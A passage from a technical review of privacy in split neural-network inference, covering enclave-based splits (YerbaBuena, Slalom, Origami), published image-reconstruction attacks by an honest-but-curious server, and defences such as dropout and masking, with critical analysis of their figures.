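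The figures in the final version are harder to follow. Its text gives the first layer a lowest divergence of 3.08, above the 3.00 for a uniform guess. The first layer would therefore already pass, which does not fit a cut after the fourth layer unless the second or third falls back below 3.00.

| Network | Layers | Cut in the earlier version | Cut in the final version | Computation inside the enclave | Computation outside |
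|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet Reference | 17 | after layer 3 | after layer 4 | 20.9% | 79.1% |
| Extraction | 28 | after layer 6 | after layer 3 | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| DenseNet | 306 | after layer 21 | after layer 21 | 30.3% | 69.7% |

Two of the three cuts moved between versions, and one reason may be that the uniform line depends on the photograph. For N classes, the divergence of the uniform guess equals log N minus the entropy of the network's prediction. With 1,000 classes, the line is at 6.9 when the network gives one class all the probability and at 0 when it gives every class the same probability. The drop from 3.88 to 3.00 for the same network suggests that the final version used a different photograph, or several. A photograph that is hard to classify lowers the line, so its features pass the test at an earlier layer. A customer would need to run the test on many typical images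 and choose the cut for the image that needs the latest one.

Shortcut connections affect where DenseNet can sensibly be split. Its layers form four blocks, and within a block, each layer's output also goes directly to all the later layers. In the first block, the lowest divergence falls from 5.07 at the fourth layer to 2.49 at the fifth. The fifth layer's output looks more like the photograph because it includes copies of features from the earlier layers. No such connections run from one block to the next, so the end of the first block, at layer 21, is the first sensible place to split the network. Gu and colleagues suggest the end of the second block, at layer 59, for more cautious users.

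### What the protection cost

Gu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Extraction, using a desktop Intel i7-6700 processor. With standard compiler settings, total time per image rose by 12% with one layer in the enclave and by 28% with ten. Most of the increase came from starting the enclave, which they counted for every image, although a real service would start it once and keep it running.

With more aggressive compiler settings, computing inside the enclave brought the overhead to between 1.64 and 2.54 times the unprotected case. The unprotected program sped up but the protected layers did not, and Gu and colleagues suspect this is because a setting for faster arithmetic had no effect inside the enclave.

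These tests use only processors, so they leave out the main reason for splitting the network, which is to run the later layers on a GPU. Darknet's timings give a rough estimate of about 106 + 4 = 110 milliseconds per image if 10.9% of Extraction's work runs on one processor core and the rest on a GPU. This ignores the enclave's own overhead and the time for moving data. The split would be about nine times faster than the processor core alone, but still 23 times slower than the GPU alone. The three protected layers take nearly all of that time, so each layer added to the front part would slow the system considerably.

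### Looking like the image and determining the image

The test measures only the first of the three leaks, visible likeness, and only indirectly. The second copy of the network was trained on colour photographs, so it may well misclassify a greyscale outline that a person would recognise at once. It also responds only to features that help distinguish its classes. The speed and the map on the Tesla's dashboard have little bearing on whether the picture shows a limousine or a cab, so a feature map could keep them legible and still score as harmless.

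A more basic weakness is that the test judges each feature map alone, while an attacker has all of them. Suppose one feature map contains pure static and another contains the same static with the photograph added. Neither is recognizable, so both would probably pass, yet subtracting the first from the second gives the photograph exactly. Trained filters do not produce such a simple pair, but the equations for recovering an image from a convolutional layer also combine many outputs that individually show very little.

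The sizes of the features at the chosen cuts make this a practical concern. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the third layer of Extraction outputs 192 feature maps of 56 by 56 values, or 602,112 numbers, which is four times as many as in the image. In the Darknet Reference Model, the features after the fourth layer have two thirds as many numbers as the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained photographically faithful pictures from layers of AlexNet whose features had less than half as many numbers as the image. This is enough to show, without inverting these particular layers, that the test gives no assurance against an attacker who knows the front part.

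Gu and colleagues treat the person who looks at features and the attacker who reconstructs images as two separate adversaries. In their design, the depth of the cut hides the picture from a casual viewer, but stopping the attacker depends on keeping the front part of the network encrypted and secret. They conclude that this secrecy defeats every reconstruction method they knew of. Their argument is sound for the two methods from the mid-2010s.

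YerbaBuena identifies one kind of network that its design cannot protect, the autoencoder. An autoencoder's later layers reconstruct its input, so they are themselves an inversion network, and the server would run them outside the enclave.

For classifiers, the protection depends on keeping the front layers secret. All three test networks can be downloaded free from Darknet's page. A server that receives the plaintext back part of one of them can compare its weights with the published file, recognise the network, and download the front part along with the class names, so encryption adds nothing. An owner who starts from a published network and retrains only the last layers is equally exposed, because the first layers stay as published. The design suits networks whose owners trained every layer privately.

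Side channels, such as timing or patterns of memory access, can also reveal some details of the front part. Gu and colleagues considered it exceedingly difficult to recover an image this way, because a neural network's pattern of memory access does not depend on the input. But they accepted that an attacker might learn the size of the input, the spacing of the filters or the type of activation function. Even without the weights, these details would help an attacker imitate the front part.

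A few months later, members of the same group extended the split to training in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018). Their system lets several parties train one network on their pooled, encrypted images, and repeats the KL test after each pass through the data because the weights keep changing. For an 18-layer network, the test results supported keeping the first four layers in the enclave throughout training. Every party receives the finished network and can decrypt its front part, so the images stay safe only if no party passes that part to the server's operator. Gu and colleagues expect the parties not to do this, but the system doesn't prevent it.

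The argument from secrecy also holds only if an attacker needs either the real weights or real pairs of images and features. Zecheng He and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker with neither could reconstruct images by first training a substitute for the front part of the network.

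## Attacks by the server in split inference, 2019

Mahendran and Vedaldi, and Dosovitskiy and Brox, inverted feature maps to learn what a network retains of an image. Zecheng He and colleagues used the same two ideas, plus a new one, to reconstruct private images as an attack. A trusted device runs the first part of a classifier, and the attacker is the server that runs the rest. Security researchers call such a server "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but studies everything it receives.

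He and colleagues attacked two small networks. LeNet has two convolutional and three fully connected layers and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, which are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The other network has six convolutional and two fully connected layers and sorts the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, about a fiftieth of what VGG-16 takes in. They cut the CIFAR-10 network after its first, fourth and sixth convolutions. The first convolution has 64 filters of three by three pixels, as in VGG-16, so the features again contain around 20 times as many numbers as the image.

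They took the features before ReLU at the first cut and after it at the other two. A real device would probably apply ReLU before sending the features, since it takes almost no computation. Without ReLU, the attacker has all the linear equations for the pixels, so the results for the first cut are close to a best case for the attacker.

### With the weights: searching for the image

The white-box attack is a simplified version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. If f₁ is the front part and x₀ the hidden image, the server looks for the image x that minimises

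‖f₁(x) − f₁(x₀)‖² + λ · TV(x)

TV is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, here with the exponent β = 1. The search starts from a uniform grey square and takes 500 steps for a shallow cut or 5,000 smaller steps for a deep cut.

The weight λ sets how much the search relies on the assumption that pictures are smooth. It should grow with depth, because deeper features constrain the image less. For LeNet, He, Zhang and Lee (2020), in their follow-up paper *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, set λ to 0.1 for cuts after the first fully connected layer and to 0 for every earlier cut, so the search used no image prior at the convolutional layers.

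The last column of the table converts PSNR into a typical error per pixel, on the scale from 0 to 255.

| Features after | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 1st convolution | 39.7 | 0.997 | 3 |
| LeNet, 2nd convolution | 15.1 | 0.600 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 1st convolution | 37.6 | 0.996 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 4th convolution | 19.5 | 0.694 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 6th convolution | 13.4 | 0.163 | 55 |

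He et al. count a reconstructed image as unrecognisable if its SSIM is below 0.3. By that threshold, CIFAR-10 photographs can be recognisably reconstructed from the features after four convolutions, but not after six.

Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically lie about a quarter of the full range away from mid-grey, so a blank grey square has a PSNR of roughly 12 decibels against an average photograph. Reconstructions from the output of the sixth convolution scored little more than one decibel higher after 5,000 search steps. The follow-up paper treats a PSNR above 10 decibels as a sign of a recognisable picture, but a blank square would also exceed that threshold, so SSIM is the better guide here.

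### With queries: learning the inverse

The server's operator could become a black-box attacker by signing up as an ordinary customer. The app would convert the operator's own photographs into features and send them to the server, so the operator would have the original photograph for each set of features.

The server trains an inversion network g on these pairs to minimise the average squared pixel error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did. The design of g need not resemble that of the front part, and He and colleagues deliberately used a different one. They tried three kinds of query images on each network. The table gives the SSIM for CIFAR-10, with the PSNR in brackets.

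| Query images | 1st convolution | 4th convolution | 6th convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own training images | 0.999 (49.9) | 0.694 (19.8) | 0.312 (15.4) |
| Other images from the same collection | 0.999 (49.0) | 0.680 (19.4) | 0.220 (14.0) |
| Random noise | 1.000 (48.6) | 0.293 (12.8) | 0.044 (12.4) |

The attacker gains little from having the exact training images, except perhaps at the deepest cut. The kind of image matters a great deal, but only from the fourth convolution on. After the first convolution, an inversion network trained only on random noise reconstructed photographs almost perfectly. The missing ReLU probably explains this, because undoing a set of weighted sums is the same calculation for noise as for a photograph. Deeper in the network, the features lack information that g has to fill in using patterns learned from its training images, and it can't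 learn the patterns of photographs from noise. LeNet fits this explanation less well, since noise queries lowered its SSIM to 0.72 even after the first convolution, compared with 0.99 or more for digits.

With photographs as queries, the black-box attack did about as well as the white-box search after the fourth convolution and better after the sixth, where its SSIM was 0.312 or 0.220, against 0.163 for the search. Both attacks worked from the same features, so the white-box score was low because the search was weak. It relied only on the assumption that pictures tend to be smooth. An attacker who has the weights can generate as many pairs of images and features as needed and train the same inversion network. He and colleagues recommend the inversion network to white-box attackers who have suitable photographs, and the search to those who don't.

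### With neither: building a substitute front part

The query-free attacker cannot look inside the front part or send anything through it. But the server still holds the back part, f₂, and that back part was trained together with the hidden layers. He and colleagues use it to train a substitute front part, g, by minimising

(1/m) · sum over i of CrossEntropy(f₂(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the attacker's own m images and the yᵢ are their correct labels. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so it is zero when the network gives that class probability 1. Training changes only the weights of g, not those of f₂. Once g and f₂ together classify well, the server runs the white-box search with g in place of the real front part.

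The idea works to the extent that the back part gives correct answers for only one kind of input. Suppose its filters treat the twelfth feature map as showing vertical edges and the fortieth as showing blue patches. If a substitute puts these features in other maps, the back part will give wrong answers, and training will correct the substitute.

The correction is indirect, however, because it depends only on the final class. If the back part uses only the sum of two features, a substitute that outputs 10 and 30 classifies as well as a real front part that outputs 30 and 10. Searching through this substitute for an image with features 30 and 10 then finds the wrong picture. Deeper splits leave more room for such mismatches. The first convolution of the CIFAR-10 network has 1,728 weights to imitate, and the first four together have about 260,000.

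He and colleagues varied the attacker's images and knowledge of the architecture. For example, they tested the wrong architecture at the first cut by giving the substitute two convolutional layers instead of one. The table gives the SSIM for CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker has | 1st convolution | 4th convolution | 6th convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images, right architecture | 0.910 | 0.175 | 0.042 |
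| Similar images, right architecture | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Training images, wrong architecture | 0.634 | 0.271 | 0.025 |
| Similar images, wrong architecture | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

When the network was split after the first convolution, the server could recover a clear picture without seeing any of the hidden weights, provided it knew the architecture. When the split came after the fourth convolution, every version of the attack failed, with PSNRs between 11.3 and 12.7 decibels, about the same as for the blank square.

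Some of the smaller differences are hard to explain. After the fourth convolution, an attacker with the training images did better with the wrong architecture than with the right one. After LeNet's first convolution, an attacker with similar images reached an SSIM of 0.91, while one with the actual training images reached only 0.74. The tables report a single figure for each case and no spread between runs, so chance may explain these reversals and possibly part of the fall from 0.634 to 0.155. The digits were generally easier to recover. Even with similar images and the wrong architecture, LeNet's SSIM stayed above 0.3 at both cuts.

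A side experiment helps explain why the query-free attack failed at depth. In it, He and colleagues trained a substitute on pairs obtained through queries, to imitate the real features directly, and then ran the same search through it. After the fourth convolution this reached an SSIM of 0.689, practically the same as with the true weights. A substitute can therefore imitate four layers well enough, and the query-free version failed because correct labels are a poor guide to what the hidden layers output.

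The introduction to the 2019 paper says that the attacks succeed even without knowledge of the training data, which is true of the query-free attack only in a narrow sense. The attacker doesn't need the actual training images, but in every row of the table the attacker has labelled images of the same kind, and He and colleagues say that the substitute cannot be built without them. They advise owners to train on data whose distribution the attacker doesn't know. Few owners could do this, because the purpose of a service usually reveals the kind of data. As the follow-up paper points out, anyone can collect faces to attack a face recogniser.

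### The drop at fully connected layers

He and colleagues tested how depth affects the attack by running the query-free version on LeNet at every possible cut. The reconstructions worsened through the convolutional and pooling layers, then deteriorated sharply at the first fully connected layer.

They give two reasons. First, each output of a convolution depends on a small patch of the picture, and its place in the grid shows where that patch was, whereas each output of a fully connected layer mixes values from the whole picture. Second, a fully connected layer usually has far fewer outputs than inputs.

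Mixing mainly hinders an attacker who has to guess the weights. A white-box attacker, who knows the weights, can undo it by solving equations if there are enough outputs, so protection against that attacker has to come from the smaller number of outputs. The layer-by-layer test used only the weakest of the three attacks, so the drop overstates the protection. Dosovitskiy and Brox, who trained on pairs of images and features, recovered the colours and rough layout of photographs from all three of AlexNet's fully connected layers.

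He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the trusted side. Because these layers come last, the device would also have to run every convolution, which they concede may be too much for it. In VGG-16, the device would compute all 13 convolutions and store the 411 MB of weights in the first fully connected layer. The server would do about 21 million of the roughly 15.5 billion multiplications needed for one image, or a little over 0.1%.

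For AlexNet, the advice rules out splitting just before the first fully connected layer, the split that made Neurosurgeon twice as fast as uploading the image over Wi-Fi. Networks in the widely used ResNet family have only one fully connected layer, at the end, so following the advice means running the whole network on the device and giving up split inference.

### Noise and dropout

The follow-up paper tested less demanding defences against the white-box search. The first was random noise, added either to the image before the front part processes it or to the features before they leave the device. On MNIST, He and colleagues could keep the classifier's accuracy above 95% only with noise so weak that the reconstructions still had an SSIM above 0.4. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar, and they concluded that noise strong enough to defeat their attacks reduces accuracy too much.

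Their alternative was dropout, in which the device sets each feature to zero with probability r and sends the rest unchanged. A network usually tolerates this because many features are redundant. On LeNet, hiding the picture took an r of 0.9 just after the first ReLU but only 0.2 after the second pooling layer. After the fourth convolution of the CIFAR-10 network, an r of 0.6 left nothing recognisable. Dropping features there brought the SSIM below 0.25 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8%.

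These results depend on the attacker not adapting to the defence. The attacker searches for an image whose features match everything received, including artificial zeros that the real image never caused. An attacker who knew of the defence could ignore all zeros and match only the remaining values, which are exact. If pooling halves the grid as usual, the features after the fourth convolution contain about ten times as many numbers as the image, and about four times as many after 60% are dropped. A camera that sends several frames of a still scene would reveal even more, because each frame loses different features. After five frames, the server would have received about 92% of the features at least once.

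Dropout also did less well when another group tested it. In *Ensembler*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) tried it against a query-free attack on ResNet-18, cut after the first convolution, with CIFAR-10 images. It reduced the SSIM from 0.49 to 0.35, still above the 0.3 line.

### Whether a secret front part protects the image

Gu and colleagues argued that YerbaBuena's encrypted front part prevents reconstruction, because every known method needed either the weights or pairs of images and features. The query-free attack needs neither. It requires the features and the plaintext back part, both of which YerbaBuena gives the server, and a set of labelled images of the right kind, which the server can often collect. The design's authenticated encryption stops the server from sending its own images through the enclave, but this attack doesn't require the server to send any.

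YerbaBuena's enclave also hides the class names, which does make the attack harder. To train a substitute, the server has to know which of the back part's outputs means "ship" and which means "frog". He and colleagues assume that it does. With ten classes, a server might find the right assignment by trial and error, but with a thousand this would be much harder, and they did not test it.

In their experiments, the input images did not stay secret when the network was cut after the first convolution, but they did when it was cut after the fourth or later. YerbaBuena cuts its two smaller networks after two convolutions and at least one pooling layer, a depth that the CIFAR-10 experiments did not test. Liu and colleagues also measured an attack at a shallow cut. Their SSIM without any defence was 0.49, well below 0.91, but their server had a harder task because the device also kept the network's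 last layer. They attribute the attack's success to the many weights that a shallow cut leaves on the server, which reveal a lot about what the missing layer must output.

The failure at depth is evidence of a weakness in the 2019 method more than of the protection secrecy gives. The method trains the substitute on labels alone, although the server also receives real features with every request. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) found a way to use these features in split learning, where the device and the server train the network together and the server tries to reconstruct the training images. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats split learning separately from split inference because the server has a different role in each. Attacks in both settings use the same idea of a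 substitute front part.

Zhu and colleagues first tried the plain version on CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-20 with 15 of its 20 layers on the device. The substitute classified its own images about as well as the real front part classified the client's, but the reconstructions failed because the substitute had learned different features.

They then added a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the substitute's features from the real ones sent by the device. The substitute is trained both to classify correctly and to produce features that the discriminator classifies as real. This brings its features closer to the device's, even though the server and the device have no images in common. A second discriminator does the same for the reconstructed images, comparing them with real photographs.

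Together, the two discriminators reduced the mean squared error from 0.061 to 0.021, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio from about 12 dB, the level of the blank square, to nearly 17 dB. Almost all of the improvement came from the discriminator for features. The error was 0.023 with that discriminator alone and 0.058 with only the other one. Not knowing the architecture raised the error only slightly, to 0.026, so hiding the architecture protects much less than the 2019 tables suggest.

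Zhu and colleagues consider split inference the more vulnerable of the two because its front part stays fixed while the attacker studies it, but they did not run this attack on split inference. A server that answers thousands of requests a day would soon have plenty of real features for the discriminator, but it would still need labelled images that fit the network's classes.

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't require a set of images. The attacker knows only the architecture of the front part and has to guess both its weights and the image. The attack adjusts the image and the weights in turn, holding the other fixed, until the features match. On small networks, it produced better pictures than the query-free attack did without suitable data.

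Matching the features is weak evidence of a correct reconstruction when the attacker can adjust both the weights and the pixels. A feature of 6 may come from a weight of 2 and a pixel of 3, or from a weight of 1 and a pixel of 6. Erdoğan and colleagues report that an inversion network trained on 12 to 76 queries did as well as their attack. When Zhu and colleagues tried Erdoğan's attack on ResNet-20, the reconstructed images were unrecognisable at every cut they tested.

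If the plaintext back part is the weak point, a defender can try to make it less informative. In the defence Liu and colleagues propose, the server runs ten different back parts on the same features and returns all ten results. The device secretly combines four of them and computes the last layer itself. A server that trains its substitute against the wrong selection learns the wrong front part. The defence lowered the SSIM from 0.49 to 0.29 for the best attack through a single back part and to 0.06 for an attack through all ten. It also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

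Liu and colleagues argue that trying every selection is impractical and that the server could not tell which one was right. But ten back parts allow only 1,023 selections, and a cloud company could probably try them all for a network of this size. A recognisable photograph would be a good sign that it had found the right one.

Nearly all these experiments used very small pictures. Zhu and colleagues used pictures of up to 96 by 96 pixels, and the 2019 attacks used pictures no larger than 32 by 32. At that size, a "recognisable" picture is clear enough to tell a ship from a frog, but it could hardly show a licence plate. If the network is split after the first convolution, a larger picture is probably no safer, because the layer applies the same small filters everywhere and an attacker can invert it patch by patch. For deeper splits, the server would have to train its substitute on large labelled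 photographs, and the 2019 results don't show how well that would work.

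## Choosing the cut by training an attacker: Origami, 2019

YerbaBuena's designers chose the split point by testing whether single feature maps looked like the photograph. A more direct test is to attack each layer using all of its feature maps together, and cut where the attack fails. Narra, Lin and colleagues (2019) did this for VGG-16 in *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*. Their system, Origami, also speeds up the protected layers by sending the heavy computation from the enclave to an untrusted GPU in masked form, a technique from the earlier system Slalom. Narra, Lin and colleagues (2021) later published the work at a cloud computing conference as *Origami inference*.

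### How Slalom computes on masked data

Until ReLU follows, a convolution or a fully connected layer computes only weighted sums. If W stands for the weights and x for the input, then W(x + r) = Wx + Wr for any numbers r. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, use this property to hide x from the GPU. The enclave adds secret random numbers r, the mask, to the input. The GPU computes W(x + r), and the enclave subtracts Wr, which it has worked out in advance:

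W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

Cryptographers call this blinding. For example, a filter with weights 2 and 3 and inputs 4 and 5 should return 2 · 4 + 3 · 5 = 23. Adding a mask of 7 and 1 changes the inputs to 11 and 6, so the GPU returns 2 · 11 + 3 · 6 = 40. The enclave has already computed 2 · 7 + 3 · 1 = 17 for the mask, and it subtracts 17 from 40 to get 23. The GPU does the multiplications for this image without receiving the 4 or the 5.

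Ordinary addition would still leak a little. If masks ranged from 0 to 10, anyone who saw a masked value of 14 would know that the original was at least 4. Slalom therefore uses whole numbers that wrap around at 16,777,213, as hours wrap around on a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, adding a mask of 9 to 4 gives 3. If all ten masks are equally likely, so are all ten results, whatever the original digit was. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the server cannot distinguish a run on one image from a run on any other, provided the enclave is secure and its random numbers are unpredictable. Rounding to whole numbers lowered VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.0% to 70.6%.

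ReLU has to run inside the enclave because subtracting the mask's ReLU afterward doesn't always recover the correct result. Suppose the true value is −5 and the mask is 8. The GPU would compute ReLU(3) = 3, and subtracting ReLU(8) = 8 would give −5, but the correct answer is ReLU(−5) = 0. The enclave can't prepare a better correction in advance, because the right one depends on the true value. Max pooling has a similar problem. If the values 4 and 2 get the masks 1 and 9, the GPU receives 5 and 11 and keeps the 11, which corresponds to the smaller value. So after every linear layer the data returns to the enclave, which removes the mask, applies ReLU and any pooling, and adds a new mask. ReLU and the other non-linear steps account for only about 1.5% of VGG-16's computation on a single processor thread, but adding and removing the masks is slow inside an enclave.

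Slalom can also detect when the GPU returns wrong results. The enclave holds a secret random vector s and the product sW, and checks whether s times the returned result equals sW times the input. This takes one multiplication for each input number and each output number, far fewer than computing the layer takes. Origami adopts the masking, but Narra and colleagues don't describe a check like this.

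Each mask can be used safely only once. If two photographs x₁ and x₂ got the same mask, the server could subtract one masked input from the other and obtain x₁ − x₂, in which the outlines of both would probably be visible. Every photograph therefore needs new masks and a new Wr for every linear layer, and computing Wr takes as much work as computing Wx. Slalom does this work before the photograph arrives, and Tramèr and Boneh recommend doing so for data that comes at irregular intervals. For one pass through VGG-16, Slalom stores 13.6 million values of Wr, or about 54 MB at four bytes each. The enclave encrypts them and keeps them in ordinary memory.

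Some later systems that use masking to protect the weights of language models avoid computing Wr afresh by building every mask from a small fixed set whose products with W they have stored. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that all the masks then lie in a small space that an attacker can work out by watching enough traffic. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

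Slalom hides the image from the server, but it does not hide the network's weights, since the GPU needs W in plaintext. Masking the weights in the same way, with secret numbers S, would not help because the product (W + S)(x + r) contains the term Sx, which depends on the image, so the enclave could not compute it in advance.

### Masking the early layers only

Slalom's proof covers every layer, but the enclave has to mask and unmask the data at each one. Narra and colleagues measured about 62 milliseconds per image for this work and the non-linear steps on VGG-16, and found Slalom about ten times slower overall than an unprotected GPU. Origami masks the data only up to a chosen layer. From there on, the GPU receives unmasked features and runs the rest of the network, including ReLU and pooling, without interruption.

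Slalom's proof no longer applies to those plain features. Narra and colleagues rely instead on an experiment in which their attacker could not reconstruct photographs from deep layers, so the privacy of the whole system depends on how good that attacker was.

The attacker is a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator, G, takes the features c of a photograph and outputs an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image together with c and estimates the probability that the image is the real photograph x. The discriminator tries to maximise this sum, and the generator to minimise it:

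E[log D(x, c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(c), c))]

If the discriminator gives real photographs a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the sum is −0.21. As the generator improves, its images become harder to tell from real ones. When the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of 0.5, the sum has fallen to −1.39.

Training the generator against a discriminator avoids the blur produced by an inversion network trained on pixel error. The discriminator learns to classify blurry images as fake, so the generator has to produce one sharp image.

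The procedure for choosing the split point goes through the network from the front:

1. Collect the features of the current layer for every image in the dataset.
2. Train a new conditional GAN on these pairs of images and features.
3. Compare its reconstructions with the originals by SSIM. If they are good, move on to the next layer.
4. If they are not, test the next two layers as well. If those also resist, cut at the current layer. Otherwise, continue the search from the next layer.

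Narra and colleagues assume that the attacker can send the service any number of photographs and record the features. They trained each GAN on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, making 150 passes over them on one GPU. Training took nearly seven days for the second layer and a day and a half for the seventh, whose features are smaller.

### The results for VGG-16

Narra and colleagues count pooling layers, so their layer 3 is the first pooling layer and layer 6 the second.

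| Layer | Operation | Shape | Compared with the image | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st convolution | 224 × 224 × 64 | 21 times | good |
| 2 | 2nd convolution | 224 × 224 × 64 | 21 times | good |
| 3 | 1st pooling | 112 × 112 × 64 | 5.3 times | failed |
| 4 | 3rd convolution | 112 × 112 × 128 | 10.7 times | good |
| 5 | 4th convolution | 112 × 112 × 128 | 10.7 times | worse than at layer 4 |
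| 6 | 2nd pooling | 56 × 56 × 128 | 2.7 times | failed |
| 7 | 5th convolution | 56 × 56 × 256 | 5.3 times | failed |

Past layer 7, the average SSIM stayed below 0.2. The search paused at layer 3 but continued because the image could be reconstructed from layer 4, and it ended at layer 6. Origami therefore masks the data for the first four convolutions of VGG-16 and runs the other nine convolutions and the three fully connected layers on unmasked data.

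### What the cut costs

The table compares four ways of running VGG-16 with an enclave. The speeds are relative to running the whole network inside it.

| Method | Speed | Enclave memory |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network in the enclave | 1 | 86 MB |
| First six layers in the enclave, the rest on the GPU | about 4 | 29 MB |
| Slalom (every layer masked) | 10 | 39 MB |
| Origami (masked up to layer 6) | 12.7 | 39 MB |

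The network fits into 86 MB, although its weights take up more than 500 MB, because the enclave loads the weights of the largest layers only when it computes those layers. This slows the baseline: its three fully connected layers account for less than 1% of the multiplications but take about 40% of the running time, and half of that time goes to moving data. Part of each speedup therefore comes from not loading these weights into the enclave. Slalom and Origami each need 39 MB, of which 12 MB hold the masks and the values for removing them. They need the same amount because both mask the first two convolutions, which produce the largest feature maps.

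On VGG-19, which is slightly deeper than VGG-16, Slalom ran 11 times as fast as the enclave alone, and Origami ran 15.1 times as fast. An unprotected GPU was still about eight times faster than Origami.

Origami takes about 21% less time per image than Slalom on VGG-16. The gain is modest because the early layers have by far the largest feature maps. The first four convolutions produce 9.6 million of the 13.6 million numbers that Slalom unmasks, or 71%. Origami does not mask the later layers, but this only reduces the time spent in the enclave from 62 to 47 milliseconds.

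The share of the computation is smaller. A convolution with filters of k by k positions needs

k² · height · width · input channels · output channels

multiply-accumulate operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition. For the first four convolutions of VGG-16, this gives:

| Convolution | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 · 224 · 224 · 3 · 64 | 0.09 billion |
| 2nd | 9 · 224 · 224 · 64 · 64 | 1.85 billion |
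| 3rd | 9 · 112 · 112 · 64 · 128 | 0.92 billion |
| 4th | 9 · 112 · 112 · 128 · 128 | 1.85 billion |
| Total | | 4.71 billion |

The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a total of 15.5 billion for the whole network, so about 30% of the work comes before the cut. With a plain split, the enclave does this 30% itself, so that method is only about four times as fast as the baseline.

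Origami's GPU does the same 30% on masked data, but the enclave must first have done an equal amount of work to compute Wr. The published speeds for both Slalom and Origami leave out this preparation. A server with a constant stream of requests would have no idle time for it, so the enclave would have to do it while serving requests. With Slalom, that would be 15.5 billion operations per image, and Slalom would lose most of its advantage over running the network in the enclave. With Origami, it would be 4.7 billion, and Origami would probably be about as fast as the plain split. Cutting early would therefore save far more than 21% under heavy load, which gives designers a strong reason to want an early cut to be safe.

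### Why the failure at layer 3 was the attacker's

Layer 4 is a convolution whose only input is the output of layer 3. By the data processing inequality, layer 4's output cannot contain any information about the photograph that layer 3's output lacks. The GAN reconstructed photographs from layer 4 but failed at layer 3, so it must have failed to extract information that was present in layer 3's output.

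If Origami had cut at layer 3, the server could have reconstructed images without a better GAN. It would have computed layer 4 during normal inference, and could then have applied the GAN for layer 4, which worked.

Narra and colleagues call the result surprising. They explain that the features from max pooling lack "spatial relationships", and that the convolutions that follow seem to recover enough of them for a good reconstruction. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because a convolution cannot recover information that its input no longer contains. Pooling does discard the exact position of each maximum, but at layer 3 this leaves an uncertainty of only one pixel in each direction. Layers 3 and 4 also have grids of the same size, so the convolution adds no finer positions.

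A weaker version of the explanation may be true. Layer 4 may present the same information in a form that this GAN could learn from more easily. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise meaning to this idea. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to an observer, and let H be the average surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, under the best method in V. The usable information that X gives about Y is

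I(X → Y) = H(Y without X) − H(Y given X)

Suppose an attacker has to guess whether a pixel is black or white, and both are equally common. Without any features, the surprise is 1 bit. If the attacker's best method still gives each colour a probability of 0.5 with the features from layer 3, that layer contains no usable information for that attacker. If the method gives the right colour a probability of 0.99 with the features from layer 4, the surprise falls to about 0.01 bits, so layer 4 contains about 0.99 bits of usable information. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which a reader can't understand until somebody decrypts it.

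However, whether information is usable depends on the observer. A reader with the key can use the ciphertext, and layer 3 was likewise useless only to an attacker who did not think of computing layer 4 from it. Adding VGG-16's third convolution, with its published weights, to the front of the generator would have removed the difference between the two layers.

Other researchers had already inverted the same layer. In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) trained decoders, which are effectively inversion networks, on the output of each of VGG-16's five pooling layers. They used ordinary pixel error and no GAN. They describe the reconstructions from the higher layers as blurry, which suggests that those from the first pooling layer were clear.

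Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of decoders that also received the position of each maximum, which pooling discards. With these positions, the decoders recovered shapes well even from the fifth pooling layer. They concluded that local positions were almost the only information the network had lost. A server would not receive the positions from pooling done inside the enclave, so its reconstructions would be closer to those of the decoders without them.

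Their experiment also casts doubt on the cut that Origami did choose, layer 6, which is the second of the five pooling layers. A year later, Li, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Style Transfer via Feature Transforms*, trained decoders for five layers of VGG-19 as part of a tool for repainting photographs in the style of an artwork. One decoder starts from the first convolution of the third group, which is Origami's layer 7, and two start from deeper layers. Neither group reports SSIM, so their results can't be compared directly with Origami's. But Li and colleagues needed decoders that could reproduce the original photograph from unaltered features, and they used these decoders well past the point where Origami stops masking. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had also preserved details of the particular object at every convolutional layer of VGG-16.

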